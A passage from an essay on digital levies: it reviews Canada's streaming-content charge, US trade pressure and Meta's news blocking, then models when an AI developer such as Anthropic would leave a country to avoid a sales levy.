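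In July the government said it would eliminate the original 5% charge too. The US trade representative said Canada wouldn't "really get credit" for the concession, according to CityNews' *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead* (2026), and the trade talks still collapsed in August. Geist, a long-standing critic of the charge, concluded in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Making Taxpayers Pay* (2026) that the policy had shifted the cost from the companies to the public. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, denies that the public money was a response to American pressure.

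Ottawa hasn't decided what comes next. The Canadian Press' *Federal government won't clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026) reports that in November it had budgeted the C$600 million for only one year and wouldn't rule out future contributions. Miller wants to replace a levy with a requirement that streamers invest a minimum amount in Canadian programmes, according to Head Topics' *Government Won't Clarify if Streamers Must Pay for Canadian Content in Future*. The streamers' association says global studios and streamers already invest $5.3 billion a year in Canada, so a low minimum might not increase investment.

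By late November the government had issued no new instructions to the regulator, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *A Review Of The Governor In Council’s General Power Of Direction* (2026). More than two years after the regulator announced the charge, the government hadn't collected any of it, according to Head Topics' *Minister Miller says Ottawa will eventually make streamers pay fair share*.

Meta withdrew from part of the Canadian market after a 2023 law required large platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers if they carried news. It blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada but kept the rest of its business there. Meta had said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. In Australia, Meta blocked news in 2021 when a similar law was about to pass, then restored it after about a week once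 the government offered amendments.

An AI developer would have to give up much more to avoid a levy on all its sales. Let R be its yearly sales in a country, t the levy rate and C the other costs of obeying the country's rules. Let m be the share of revenue left after the costs of serving and winning customers, and f the share of that lost income that it could replace by selling elsewhere. Leaving pays only if

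tR + C > (1 − f)mR

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. This doesn't subtract research costs, but Anthropic would have to pay those whether or not it sold in any particular country. If it sold $10 million a year in a country with a 0.1% levy and couldn't replace those sales, leaving would make sense only if the other costs of staying exceeded about $6.6 million a year. Even a 15% levy would leave it with 51 cents of every dollar.

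A threat to leave is much more credible when computing is scarce, because the developer can use the same machines to serve customers elsewhere. If Anthropic could replace 90% of the lost income, other costs of only $650,000 would make leaving worthwhile. But the shortage may end, and customers who have switched to a rival may not come back.

A developer could credibly leave a small country that imposed its own expensive testing rules, or withhold its newest model there and keep selling older ones. It could hardly leave the United States, where it has its staff, investors and many of its largest customers. Leaving the whole EU to avoid a small levy would make little sense. Moving a training run abroad is easier than giving up customers, which is another reason to charge developers for their sales in a country instead of for training there.

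A smaller country has more to fear from American tariffs than from developers leaving. It could reduce the risk of tariffs by acting with other countries, charging domestic and foreign developers on the same terms, and spending the money on services they could all use. The United States might still object, because its companies would pay most of the levy. An American levy on the same companies would largely avoid this problem, and other governments could then copy it with less risk.
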